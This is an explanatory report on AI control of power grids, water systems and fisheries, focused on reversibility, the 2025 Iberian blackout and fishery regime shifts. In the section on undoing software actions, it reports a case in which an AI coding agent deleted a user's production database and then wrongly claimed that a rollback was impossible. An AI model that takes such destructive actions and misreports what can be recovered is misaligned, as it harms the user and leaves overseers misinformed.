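# Reversibility and course correction when AI manages complex interdependent systems

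## How AI is used to run power grids, water systems and fisheries

People run power grids, water systems and fisheries by monitoring what they can measure and adjusting the few things they can control. A grid operator sets the output of power stations and switches lines in and out, a water manager moves gates and pumps, and a fisheries agency decides how much boats may catch. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now most often used in this work to forecast demand or flag worn components. Sometimes it recommends an action to the person on duty, and in fewer places it issues the command itself. These systems are interdependent, so an action on one part changes conditions in others. For example, when a hydropower station stops generating, the grid loses supply and the river below the dam may lose flow.

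Whatever chooses the actions on such a system, be it a person, a fixed rule or an AI, is its controller.

### The control loop

Suppose a gauge shows that a reservoir holds 60 million cubic metres of water this morning, and a forecast predicts that 5 million more will flow in from the river during the day. The controller decides to release 3 million to the farms and towns downstream, and the gates open to match, so the reservoir should hold 62 million tomorrow. The next morning, the gauge reads 61.5 million. The missing half million may have evaporated or seeped away, or the forecast may have been too high. Either way, the controller bases its next decision on the new reading. Engineers call this cycle of measuring, deciding, acting and observing a control loop.

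The arithmetic behind it is a water balance:

S(t+1) = S(t) + I(t) − R(t) − L(t)

Here S is the stored volume on day t, I the inflow, R the release and L the losses. The controller chooses only R. Small errors in the other terms do little harm, because the controller gets a new measurement each morning and can adjust the release. This daily correction gives much weaker protection when the gauge is faulty, an effect takes months to show, or the previous day's release has already flooded a village.

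The state of the system is everything about it that matters for the next decision. For a reservoir, this includes the stored volume, the season, the expected inflow and farmers' orders. The action is what the controller does, which here means how much water it releases. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, such as "release 3 million a day while the reservoir is more than half full, and 2 million otherwise". The reward is a number that scores each step. For the reservoir, it might be the value of the water and electricity delivered, minus a large penalty whenever the river downstream rises above flood level. The designer chooses what the reward includes, and anything left out, such as the fish below the dam, doesn't affect the score. A simulator is a computer program that calculates the effects of an action without anyone operating the real gates.

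Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Training starts with a more or less random policy and runs it through thousands of simulated years. After each run, the training program adjusts the policy to make actions that led to a higher total reward more likely. The total is usually a weighted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 per day, a loss one year away counts for about 2.5% of the same loss today. The finished policy is generally a neural network, a very large adjustable formula that computes an action from the state. Engineers don't write the policy's rules and can't simply read them from the network.

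Controlling a power grid requires much more data than controlling a reservoir. In the simulated grid of *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026), the controller receives the loading of 59 power lines, the switching state of each line, the charge of a storage unit and the output of ten adjustable generators. Twelve more generators behave like wind or solar plants, and the controller cannot adjust them. Each adjustable generator can run at one of five power levels, which allows nearly ten million combinations. Because the true demand is uncertain, the controller works from an estimate. A simpler rule-based controller in the same study reacted to the current estimate and did not explicitly account for stored energy or later consequences. Reinforcement learning is attractive here because it maximises a sum that includes later consequences.

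*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) includes a worked example of electric car charging that shows the difference between a reward and a constraint. The state includes the battery's charge, the time left before the driver returns and the prices for buying and selling power. The action is the rate of charging or discharging. The reward is the income from selling power back to the grid, minus the cost of charging, minus the gap between the battery's charge and its target. A separate constraint requires the battery to reach that target by a stated time. Good enough prices can outweigh the reward's penalty for missing the target, but no price should be able to outweigh the constraint. Engineers treat some constraints as hard limits that apply at every instant and others as soft limits on a total over time, which allow brief violations.

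### Advice, automatic control and agents

AI can advise the human operators who run a power grid. At the State Grid company in Jiaxing, a city in eastern China, a system called Qihang detects anomalies, drafts work orders and places voice calls for the dispatchers who run the local network. China Daily (2025) describes a dispatcher who used it to deal with a power line that a safety switch had cut off. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that operates most of the Texas grid, describes the same role for machine learning in real-time operations, where it supplies insights and recommendations and operators decide. Operators remain in control, but that control may be weaker in practice when they receive more alerts than anyone can read.

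Under automatic control within fixed limits, a person no longer makes each decision. The best-known example is the reinforcement-learning system that the AI company DeepMind built to cool Google's data centres. Every five minutes, it collects readings from thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of various cooling settings, and picks the one that should use the least energy within the safety constraints. A conventional local control system then checks the chosen action before carrying it out. DeepMind and Google later tried the approach on commercial cooling systems at two sites and saved about 9% and 13% of the energy.

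An agent built on a language model takes a goal in ordinary words, breaks it into steps, calls on tools such as a database or a program that calculates power flows, reads the results and decides what to do next. It can take any action its tools permit, in any order, so its possible actions are much harder to list than those of a cooling controller, which picks from settings its designers listed beforehand. Researchers have proposed such agents for power dispatch, the minute-by-minute matching of generation to demand, but the agents that utilities show in public do desk work. In July 2026, China Southern Power Grid (2026) demonstrated a planning agent, MegaWatt Yunrui, that wrote a report on a local network in ten minutes. The report, which engineers can reject before any cable is laid, included a risk assessment and recommended layouts.

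The same kind of AI can leave people with more or less control. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, sort AI in critical infrastructure by the human's role. Under full automation, nobody takes part in routine decisions. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself, but a supervisor watches and can interrupt. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each action. With a human "in command", people set the goals, limits and conditions for escalation, and the AI works within them. Sharma and Pursiainen would have a person approve the steps in restoring service after a failure, because an error there could do major harm, but would fully automate millisecond balancing of the grid, because people are too slow.

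A learned policy is not always the right replacement for a human operator. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* lists relay protection, the automatic switches that isolate a fault within milliseconds, as unsuitable for reinforcement learning because training cannot cover every possible fault and the response may come too late. Conventional logic with predefined rules already does this job. The review also rules out the core dispatch of a large grid, since a learned controller may occasionally violate an operating limit. It excludes situations with little data, such as extreme weather, even though that is when operators most need help.

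### What is in use in late 2026

Most of the AI that utilities report using does not control equipment. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service; the state's regulator now wants a report on such uses twice a year. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) adds forecasting demand and ranking maintenance jobs. Grid companies also use machine learning in planning. ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the studies that precede a new connection to the grid (Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*), and Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* describes similar work at Duke Energy and at PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. A poor forecast or connection study can be expensive, but somebody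 has to act on it before anything physical changes.

State Grid, China's largest grid company, has installed its Guangming model at headquarters and in 27 provincial subsidiaries, with more than 600 applications ranging from grid operation to customer service, according to the state broadcaster CRI (2025). It is unclear from this count how many applications send commands to equipment. State Grid also planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026. *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout* (Li) lists their main tasks as inspection, work on live lines, emergency response and logistics. AI is more directly involved in control in the virtual power plants of Shanghai, Jiangsu and Guangdong, which run many scattered batteries and flexible electricity users together as if they were one power station. Dialogue Earth reports that AI there predicts demand, dispatches power and steers consumers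 away from peak hours.

There are few documented cases of a learned policy acting on power equipment, and they are small. One system, DeepThermal, adjusts combustion in four large coal-fired plants in China. Its developers trained it on one to two years of operating records, so it never had to experiment on a live boiler while learning. They began with more than 800 sensors and about 100 adjustable settings. In tests of 60 to 90 minutes at three levels of plant output, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48%. These gains are worthwhile for a plant that burns coal all year, but such short tests provide little evidence about rare conditions. A second system, from Siemens Energy and Dubai's electricity and water authority, tunes four gas turbines. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, which covers these cases and the data-centre cooling,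 concludes that use has so far been limited to low-risk, small-scale systems and that most studies remain theoretical.

A pilot in Xinchang County, in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, goes further by letting the controller act on the network itself. On a hot June day, solar panels produced so much power that it began to flow backwards through the local grid. The news agency Xinhua reports that a dispatch agent trained by reinforcement learning ended the reverse flow by halting hydropower units and changing the operation of five lines. These changes look easy to reverse, since an operator can restart a turbine or return a line to its earlier setting. However, the water that a halted turbine does not use has to stay in storage or leave by another route. The report also covers only one successful day in one county.

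Learned grid control is studied much more than it is used, and most of the research takes place in simulators. Since 2019, a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network has given researchers a shared test in which an agent must keep a simulated grid running. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark from universities and several European grid operators, adds safety constraints and rules of thumb that human operators use. It reports that existing methods struggle with uncertainty, long-term goals and hard physical limits. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the gap between test grids and real ones as a significant unsolved problem. A high score in a simulator is therefore evidence about a real grid only to the extent that the simulator matches it.

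There are fewer examples from water systems. The closest AI comes to moving water is in hydropower, as in Xinchang. In July 2026 China also unveiled an AI model for very large energy bases that combine hydropower, wind and solar, with functions that include forecasting and dispatch (Yicai Global, 2026). For drinking water and wastewater, the use Sharma and Pursiainen describe is again inspection, with crawling robots and underwater vehicles checking the condition of structures.

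In fisheries and other managed ecosystems, AI is still mostly a research tool. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius et al., 2025) surveys more than 8,500 publications on subjects including oceans, freshwater and ecosystems. It treats AI as a set of methods for gathering data, building predictive models and supporting decisions, and deliberately excludes direct applications. The way fisheries are managed probably explains part of the lag. Fish stocks can't be measured directly, so an agency estimates them from surveys and catches, sets a quota perhaps once a year, and may wait several years to see the effect. An AI method that needs thousands of trials therefore has to run them in a simulator, whose accuracy is limited by the biological knowledge built into it.

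Where a controller does act, people must be able to tell when it has acted badly. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to retrace what information an AI system had used, which steps it had taken and why. Sharma and Pursiainen accept a high degree of autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time. But an operator who takes over also inherits the reservoir, grid or fish stock in its current condition, and it may no longer be possible to restore its earlier one.

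## What makes an action reversible in an interdependent system

After a mistaken release, an operator can return a reservoir's gates to their closed position within minutes, but the released water is already flowing downstream. Whether the release was reversible depends on what has to be restored: the position of the gates, the volume of water behind the dam, or the river below it.

### A working definition

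A natural system almost never returns to its exact earlier state; even a refilled reservoir holds different water in a different season. People usually need to restore a function, such as storing enough water to irrigate through the summer. Judging reversibility by function makes the definition usable, but it also lets whoever picks the function decide which losses count. If irrigation is the only function listed, a release from the dam can count as reversible even if it kills fish downstream. Rivers and fish stocks also change on their own, so it is often fairer to compare the system with the condition it would have reached without the action than with its condition the day before.

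Suppose the manager releases 10 million cubic metres too much. In the wet season, with 5 million flowing in each day and the gates shut, the reservoir makes up the loss in two days. In the dry season it may gain only 100,000 a day, so recovery takes 100 days. If farmers need the water in six weeks, the release is reversible in the wet season but not in the dry season. The manager could instead buy water from a neighbouring district, if that district agrees to sell. Because refilling depends on rain, the manager can only estimate how likely the reservoir is to recover in time.

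An action is therefore reversible if the people responsible have some course of action that returns the system to an equivalent condition within a stated time, at or below a stated cost and with at least a stated probability. In symbols, action a in state s is reversible when

max over π in Π of P(the system reaches E within time T at cost C or less | s, a, π) ≥ q

Here E is the set of conditions that count as equivalent, Π is the set of courses of action open to the people responsible, and q is the required probability. For the reservoir, E might be "at least 60 million cubic metres", T six weeks, C €1 million and q 90%. A different deadline or budget can change whether the same action counts as reversible.

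Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, call a decision irreversible when its expected cost of reversal is large, counting legal, financial and political obstacles as well as physical ones. This definition allows for degrees of irreversibility and covers the common case in which an operator could physically reverse a step but lacks permission. However, an average can hide a small chance that reversal is impossible at any price. If reversal costs €1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and is impossible in the last, the expected cost depends on the value someone assigns to the impossible case. Shu and Wei would keep AI systems from taking irreversible decisions, so the threshold for a "large" cost determines which decisions they would rule out.

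### Undoing, compensating and restoring software

Undoing an action restores the earlier condition, whereas compensation leaves the loss in place and gives the injured party something else of value. Euronews' *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout* (2026) covers a lawsuit in which the Spanish oil company Repsol is seeking compensation. The money might make up for the company's financial losses, but it would not undo the blackout.

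The controller's learned policy is a file, so engineers who kept an earlier version can reload it in minutes. Reloading it changes what the controller will do next, but the reservoir stays as low as the faulty version left it. The earlier version may also perform badly if its training never included a reservoir that low.

The distinction is easy to miss in computing, because the thing the software damages may be data that somebody has copied. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recounts how an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's production database and then reported that a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and recovered the data. In a second case, Google's Gemini CLI agent did not notice that its command to create a folder had failed, and it moved files one by one to a place that did not exist. The files were lost, and the agent could not get them back because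 its record of events no longer matched the disk. Both agents were wrong about the state of the system they had damaged, which is a good reason to keep both the repair and the judgement of what can be undone outside the agent that caused the damage. Vanlightly recommends logs, versioned data and read-only backups, but people must set these up before the mistake, and they cannot back up a physical system such as a river.

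### Five hard cases

Opening a circuit breaker to disconnect a power line is reversible only if the rest of the grid survives until somebody closes it again. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) describes an event in the eastern United States in April 2026. With one line already out of service, a second was taken out for work on a switch, and voltage oscillations spread over a wide area. They died away when the second line came back. In August 1996, a line in the western grid sagged into a tree and tripped, and a second tripped with it. The damping of a slow oscillation, a measure of how quickly it dies away, fell from about 8% to 2%. Later the oscillation grew from 25 to 1,600 megawatts in about seventy seconds, and the grid blacked out.

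A pumped-storage plant can recover released water by using electricity to pump it back uphill, whereas an ordinary dam's reservoir refills only from new inflow. In both cases, refilling the reservoir does not undo any flooding the release caused downstream.

A claim that an action is reversible needs to specify what can be restored. A timber company that fells old forest can replant within a year and harvest again after some decades, but the hollow trunks, the deep layers of dead wood and the species that live in them may take centuries to return, if those species survive elsewhere.

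An introduced species becomes harder to remove the longer it is left alone. Catching a few dozen animals in the first month may be easy, but removing them all may be impossible once they breed and spread. Nobody has managed to remove cane toads from mainland Australia since their release there in 1935. Even removing every animal would not bring back a native species they had driven extinct, and some ecosystems stay changed after the cause is gone (a property called hysteresis).

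Removing a dam is hard to classify as reversible or irreversible because the answer depends on the baseline. Engineers can build another dam, given permits, money and several years, but the sediment that washed downstream will not come back. Removal also partly reverses an earlier action, the building of the dam, so people who take the free-flowing river as their baseline will see it as a repair.

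### Why labels on single actions fail

Whether an action is reversible in an interdependent system depends on what else has happened, so a controller can't safely rely on labels assigned in advance. A city with two reservoirs can drain either one for repairs because the other supplies the city in the meantime. If it drains both before a dry year, it may run out of water before either refills.

Similar actions can also have very different effects. In 1996, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues opened three lines between Oregon and California, one at a time, in a computer model of the western American grid. With all three in service, damping was 4.79%. Opening either of the first two reduced it to about 2%, low but still enough for oscillations to fade. Opening the third reduced it to −4.08%, and oscillations grow when damping is negative. A controller that had tried only the first two lines would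 have had no warning about the third. The effect of a change also depends on how heavily the lines are loaded. In a small test grid, adding two lines raised damping from 4.89% to 5.34% when little power was flowing, and from 2.39% to 6.2% when a lot was.

Other people respond to an action, and their responses can be harder to reverse than the action itself. If a water agency promises farmers an extra supply, some of them will plant orchards. The agency can withdraw the water two years later, but those farmers will have dying trees instead of their old wheat fields. Shu and Wei describe a similar effect with AI. Organisations send more tasks to whichever decision-maker is quickest and cheapest, and each use makes the next more attractive because other processes have adjusted to it. Their argument comes from a mathematical model, not measurements from real organisations, but it shows how going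 back could become difficult even if nobody made an irreversible decision.

Failures can also spread from one part to the next. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, small failures most often escalate through electricity and communications networks, because nearly everything else depends on them. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible chain in the climate. Melting Arctic sea ice adds fresh water to the North Atlantic and weakens its circulation. Rainfall over South America then declines, the Amazon forest dies back, and the carbon it releases adds to the warming. Much of the research on such chains relies on simplified network models, though for power grids there are records accurate to the second.

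### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost electricity. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated under ENTSO-E, the European grid operators' association, and published its final report in March 2026. The blackout is an example of coupling, and none of the causes the panel identified involved an AI system.

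The cause was excessive voltage, which had never before brought down a European grid. To keep voltage from rising too far, a grid must absorb enough reactive power, which flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, while many power stations and large coils called shunt reactors absorb it. If the voltage gets too high, protective relays disconnect equipment to prevent damage.

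Spain's grid started 28 April 2025 with little margin. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while the usual European ceiling is 420. Some power stations were allowed to disconnect above 435. A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before, and the Spanish operator found a replacement for the night but judged one unnecessary for the rest of the day (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*).

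The chronology below follows ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | A converter in southern Spain causes a first oscillation |
| 12:19–12:22 | A second, slower oscillation runs across the European grid |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to climb as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts |
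| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the Iberian grid collapses |

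Operators had dealt with both oscillations by the standard method. They reduced exports to France, changed the settings of the direct-current link and switched in 11 lines. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that damping rose from near zero to about 6% in the first episode and 4% in the second. But the extra lines and lighter flows also raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some of the shunt reactors because the voltage had dipped at times during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and the rest could be connected only if someone decided to do so and switched it in by hand.

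Operators could have undone each of these steps on its own. Together, the steps left the grid with a higher voltage, still within the permitted range, and less equipment to hold it down. Doing nothing would also have been risky, as the events of 1996 had shown. The panel found no single cause, and according to Power Magazine, the oscillations and the response to them created the conditions for the collapse but did not directly cause it.

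The panel judged manual control too slow for the last 38 seconds. Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the 500-megawatt reduction removed about 100 megavars of absorption (the megavar is the unit of reactive power). The Granada transformer's disconnection removed another 165. The transformer's high-voltage side was at 417.9 kilovolts, below even the stricter European ceiling, but relays often measure the voltage inside a plant's own network, where operators may not see it. Each disconnection removed more absorption and raised the voltage at the plants still connected.

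T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the third wave disconnected, and that at least ten disconnections broke the rules on what equipment must withstand.

The automatic defences worked as designed, but they were designed mainly for a shortage of generation. They disconnected pumps and customers, which reduces demand, and Albustami and Taha list such disconnections among the things that raise voltage. The official alarm criteria were no better suited to the event. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds, but the European scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds, according to the incident classification from the final report, reproduced by gruizlegal (2026) in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)*.

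Albustami and Taha propose checking each possible action against the current state of the whole grid. For every candidate event, their method calculates the voltage at each relay over the next few seconds and predicts which plants would disconnect. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to further disconnections. The method needs the relay settings as input, but in Spain many of those differed from the requirements, and operators largely could not observe small solar units.

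The collapse took 27 seconds from the Granada disconnection, and restoring Spain's transmission grid took until about 04:00 the next day, roughly 2,000 times as long. Operators worked inwards from the links to France and Morocco and outwards from power stations that can start without outside electricity. The eastern link with France returned at 13:35, according to the Polish electrical engineers' association SEP. In Portugal, a hydropower station and a gas plant each restarted a small separate network. A line from Spain joined them at 18:36, and the Portuguese grid was fully restored at 00:22. Several local restarts in Spain failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise those areas from neighbouring ones. By 07:00, 99.95% of demand was back, according to the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

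By the definition above, the blackout was reversible if E is "the grid supplies its customers", T is a day and the people responsible can count on help from France and Morocco. It was not reversible if T is four hours. The probability of restoring supply is still hard to state, because nobody has ever fully tested the restoration process, according to a warning from the regulator reported in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026). Restoring power also could not reverse the deaths. The encyclopedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* counts at least seven in Spain, including three members of one family who probably died of fumes from a faulty generator.

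### How small risks add up

A controller that acts often can do irreversible harm even if each action is very unlikely to. Let p be the probability that one action causes such harm. The action is then harmless with probability 1 − p, and N independent actions are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one irreversible harm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at one in 10,000, the chance is about 1% over 100 actions, 10% over 1,000 and 63% over 10,000. A system that acts every five minutes, like the one that cools Google's data centres, reaches 10,000 actions in just under five weeks. To keep the total risk below 1% over that many actions, p would have to be about one in a million. Shu and Wei, who use this formula, warn that organisations often mistake a low error rate per action for a low overall risk. However, the one-in-10,000 figure is only an illustration. Many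 routine actions carry no risk of irreversible harm, and counting them in N overstates the total risk.

The formula also holds only if the actions are independent, and actions by the same controller rarely are. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator used in training contained a serious error. If it did, each action has a one-in-100 chance of doing irreversible harm, and if it didn't, the chance is zero. The average risk per action is still one in 10,000. But the chance of at least one harm over 10,000 actions falls from 63% to about 1%, because harm can occur only if the error exists. In that case, the expected number of harms is 100.

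Simultaneous failures are a worse risk than independent ones for any system that can survive one failure at a time. In a hypothetical grid of 20 power plants that can cope with losing two, each plant has a 1% chance of disconnecting on a given afternoon. If the plants fail independently, the chance of losing three or more is about 0.1%. If they all have the same faulty setting and fail together, it is 1%, ten times as high. Identical AI controllers at all 20 plants could create the same problem, even if each had an excellent record.

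In a cascade, one failure makes the next more likely. The calculation still works if each action gets its own probability of harm, p₁, p₂ and so on, estimated from everything that has happened before it. The overall chance of harm is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). After the transformer near Granada disconnected, the next disconnection was far more likely than it had been that morning, so an average over ordinary days would have greatly understated the risk. People can lower the later probabilities if they notice a near miss and have time to change the controller before it acts again.

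## Regime shifts: when removing the cause does not undo the change

A fish stock that shrinks when boats catch more will usually grow back when they catch less. Some stocks recover only when fishing falls far below the level that caused the decline, or not at all. Ecologists call this a regime shift, a large and lasting change in how a system behaves after it crosses a threshold. A controller that causes a regime shift may reverse its action exactly and still not get the old system back.

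### A fishery with two possible outcomes

A single equation is enough to produce this behaviour. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, use it to describe a harvested population:

dx/dt = x(1 − x/10) − c·x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the size of the stock, dx/dt is how fast it changes, and c is the harvest pressure, which depends on how many boats go out and how hard they fish. The first term is natural growth, which is small when there are few fish to breed and falls to zero at a stock of 10, the most the habitat can support. The second term is the catch, which drops when fish are scarce and hard to find, and levels off near c when they are plentiful because the boats can't handle any more. The units are arbitrary, but one unit of time is roughly how long a small, unfished stock takes to grow 2.7-fold.

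With harvest pressure at 2, the equation gives the following values.

| Stock | Growth | Catch | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.40 | +0.08 |
| 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 1.80 | +0.30 |
| 7.32 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.98 | −1.08 |

Growth and catch balance at three stock sizes. Two of them, 7.32 and 0.68, are stable, so the stock returns there after a small disturbance. The third, 2, is unstable, so a stock of 2.1 grows to 7.32 and a stock of 1.9 shrinks to 0.68. The same fishing effort can therefore leave fish plentiful or scarce, depending on whether the stock started above or below 2.

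This happens because each fish is more likely to be caught as the stock shrinks. The boats remove fish at a rate of about 27% of the stock per unit of time when the stock is 7.32, and 80% when it is 2. A decline that gets this far reinforces itself until fish are so scarce that boats rarely find them.

If the fleet grows slowly, the healthy stock declines from 7.3 at a pressure of 2 to 5.8 at 2.5 and 5.0 at 2.6. Meanwhile, the unstable balance rises from 2.0 to 3.7 and then 4.6, so ever smaller accidents could push the stock below it. At a pressure of about 2.60, the two meet at a stock of about 4.8 and both disappear. The stock then falls to the only remaining balance, at 0.44, and the catch drops by about five-sixths even though the boats are working as hard as before.

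Returning the pressure to 2.5 doesn't restore the stock, which settles at 0.46. At a pressure of 2, it settles at 0.68. The low state disappears only when the pressure falls below about 1.79, which is 31% below the level that caused the collapse. The stock then climbs to about 7.7. This gap between the pressure that causes a shift and the pressure that reverses it is called hysteresis.

A manager could also reverse the collapse with the pressure still at 2, by releasing enough young fish to raise the stock from 0.68 to just above 2. The stock would then grow to 7.32 without further help. Whether the collapse counts as reversible therefore depends on whether the manager can restock the fishery or can only restrict fishing.

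### Brief overshoots, sudden shocks and fast changes

Fishing pressure can exceed the threshold for a while without causing a lasting collapse, because the stock takes time to fall. Suppose the stock is at 7.32 when the pressure jumps from 2 to 3, 15% above the threshold. The healthy state no longer exists at that pressure, but the stock takes about 10 units of time to shrink to 2. If the manager restores the old pressure after 5 units, when the stock is at about 4.7, it recovers fully. After 12 units the stock is below 1, and restoring the old pressure leaves it in the low state.

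The deadline also depends on how far the pressure comes down. If the manager can lower it only to 2.5, the stock must still be above 3.7, which leaves about 7.5 units of time instead of 10. A slow system allows a longer overshoot but also makes the danger easy to miss. Someone who looks at the fishery after 3 units of time will see plenty of fish and may conclude that a pressure of 3 is safe.

Fang and colleagues describe simulations of linked parts of the climate system, such as ice sheets and ocean currents, in which temporarily overshooting the 1.5°C or 2°C warming targets raised the risk of tipping by up to 72%. The risk rose even when the temperature eventually settled within the Paris Agreement range. Because the simulations rely on expert estimates of each threshold, they are better evidence that overshoots add risk than of how much they add.

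A system can also shift while the pressure stays below the threshold. With a pressure of 2, a disease that cut the stock from 7.32 to 1.5 would leave it in the low state. In other systems, the speed of a change matters as well as its size. Fang and colleagues simulate a simple climate model in which the same total change in conditions tips the system at a speed setting of 0.18 but not at 0.16. When they add weak random disturbances, it tips at 0.16 too. For this kind of system, the controller needs a limit on how quickly it makes a change as well as on the size of the change.

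### Newfoundland cod

Northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador, once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to the Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). By 1992 the stock had fallen an estimated 99% from its 1962 level. Canada imposed a moratorium that year, although small inshore fisheries continued in most years afterward. The spawning stock kept falling until 1995, and the commercial fishery did not reopen until 2024.

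The harvest model alone can't account for those 32 years. Since 2004, fishing has killed less than 5% of older cod a year, so Canada cut the pressure by far more than 31%. Natural mortality, meaning death from causes other than fishing, became more important. Around 1992–94, it reached a rate that would kill about 92% of cod aged five and over in a year. It has averaged about 37% a year since 1995.

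*Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect* gives one explanation for the slow recovery. An Allee effect is a drop in growth per head when a population becomes small. The study finds that higher natural mortality at low numbers can cause this drop and so slow recovery even without fishing. This would be a feedback like the one in the harvest model, but driven by natural deaths instead of fishing.

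However, the water was also unusually cold around the time of the collapse, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991 and have not returned to their earlier numbers. If food stayed scarce, that could explain the cod's slow recovery without a second stable state. Sguotti, Otto and colleagues (2019), in *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery*, fit the histories of cod stocks to a model that allows both gradual change and sudden jumps with hysteresis. Such a fit can show that hysteresis is consistent with the record, but alternative stable states are generally difficult to prove from field data alone, as *Tipping point realized in cod fishery*, a study of Baltic cod, acknowledges.

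The North Sea is a partial comparison because the European Union reduced fishing on several species there. *Regime shift dynamics, tipping points and the success of fisheries management* finds abrupt changes in every species studied and hysteresis in all except haddock. Every species except cod responded to the lower fishing pressure, but those that responded recovered more slowly than they had declined. Hysteresis in a real fishery may therefore delay recovery for a long time, but it doesn't always prevent it.

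Northern cod now seem to be recovering. The Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, up from 338,000 in 2024, and gives it a 70% probability of being in the "Healthy Zone". That zone starts at 80% of the spawning stock that would give the largest sustainable catch. Scientists have lowered this benchmark, and the Secretariat acknowledges that the stock's status has tended to improve more than the change in biomass justifies.

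*Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026), by the conservation group Oceana Canada, goes further. It attributes the new status largely to changed benchmarks and points out that a few years ago the same amount of fish counted as critically depleted. It makes a good case about the label, but its claim that the number of cod has not meaningfully increased is harder to reconcile with an official estimate that rose by 60% in two years. That estimate is itself uncertain, and scientists had to leave out the tagging data since 2020 because they conflicted with the surveys and catches.

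In June 2026 the government raised the commercial quota by 55%, to 59,000 tonnes. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) puts total removals above 65,000 tonnes, including foreign fleets and the recreational fishery. If removals are about 64,000 tonnes a year, the official projections give a 44% chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, and a 5% chance that it will be back in the "Critical Zone". If removals stay at the 2025 level of about 43,000 tonnes, those chances are 36% and 3%. The projections assume that capelin stay about as plentiful as in recent years.

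### Shallow lakes

The theory of regime shifts in ecosystems grew largely out of work on shallow lakes, which can be clear or murky at the same nutrient level. In a clear lake, enough light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. Their roots hold the mud in place, and their leaves shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. If enough phosphorus washes in from sewage or farmland, algae multiply and shade out the plants. Waves and bottom-feeding fish then stir up the bare mud, which keeps the water murky and stops the plants from growing back.

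Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its clear water in the late 1960s, as phosphorus from sewage built up. The authorities sharply reduced the phosphorus in 1979, but clear water didn't return to most of the lake until the 1990s.

Lake managers have also tried removing the fish that eat algae-grazing animals, or adding predators that eat those fish, hoping to push the lake back across the boundary into its clear state. Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues (2022), in *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy*, report that this reduced turbidity in the short to medium term but that the long-term results were less positive. One reason is that the mud keeps releasing nutrients it stored years earlier, so the pressure on the lake falls less than measurements of the incoming water suggest.

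### How a threshold might give warning

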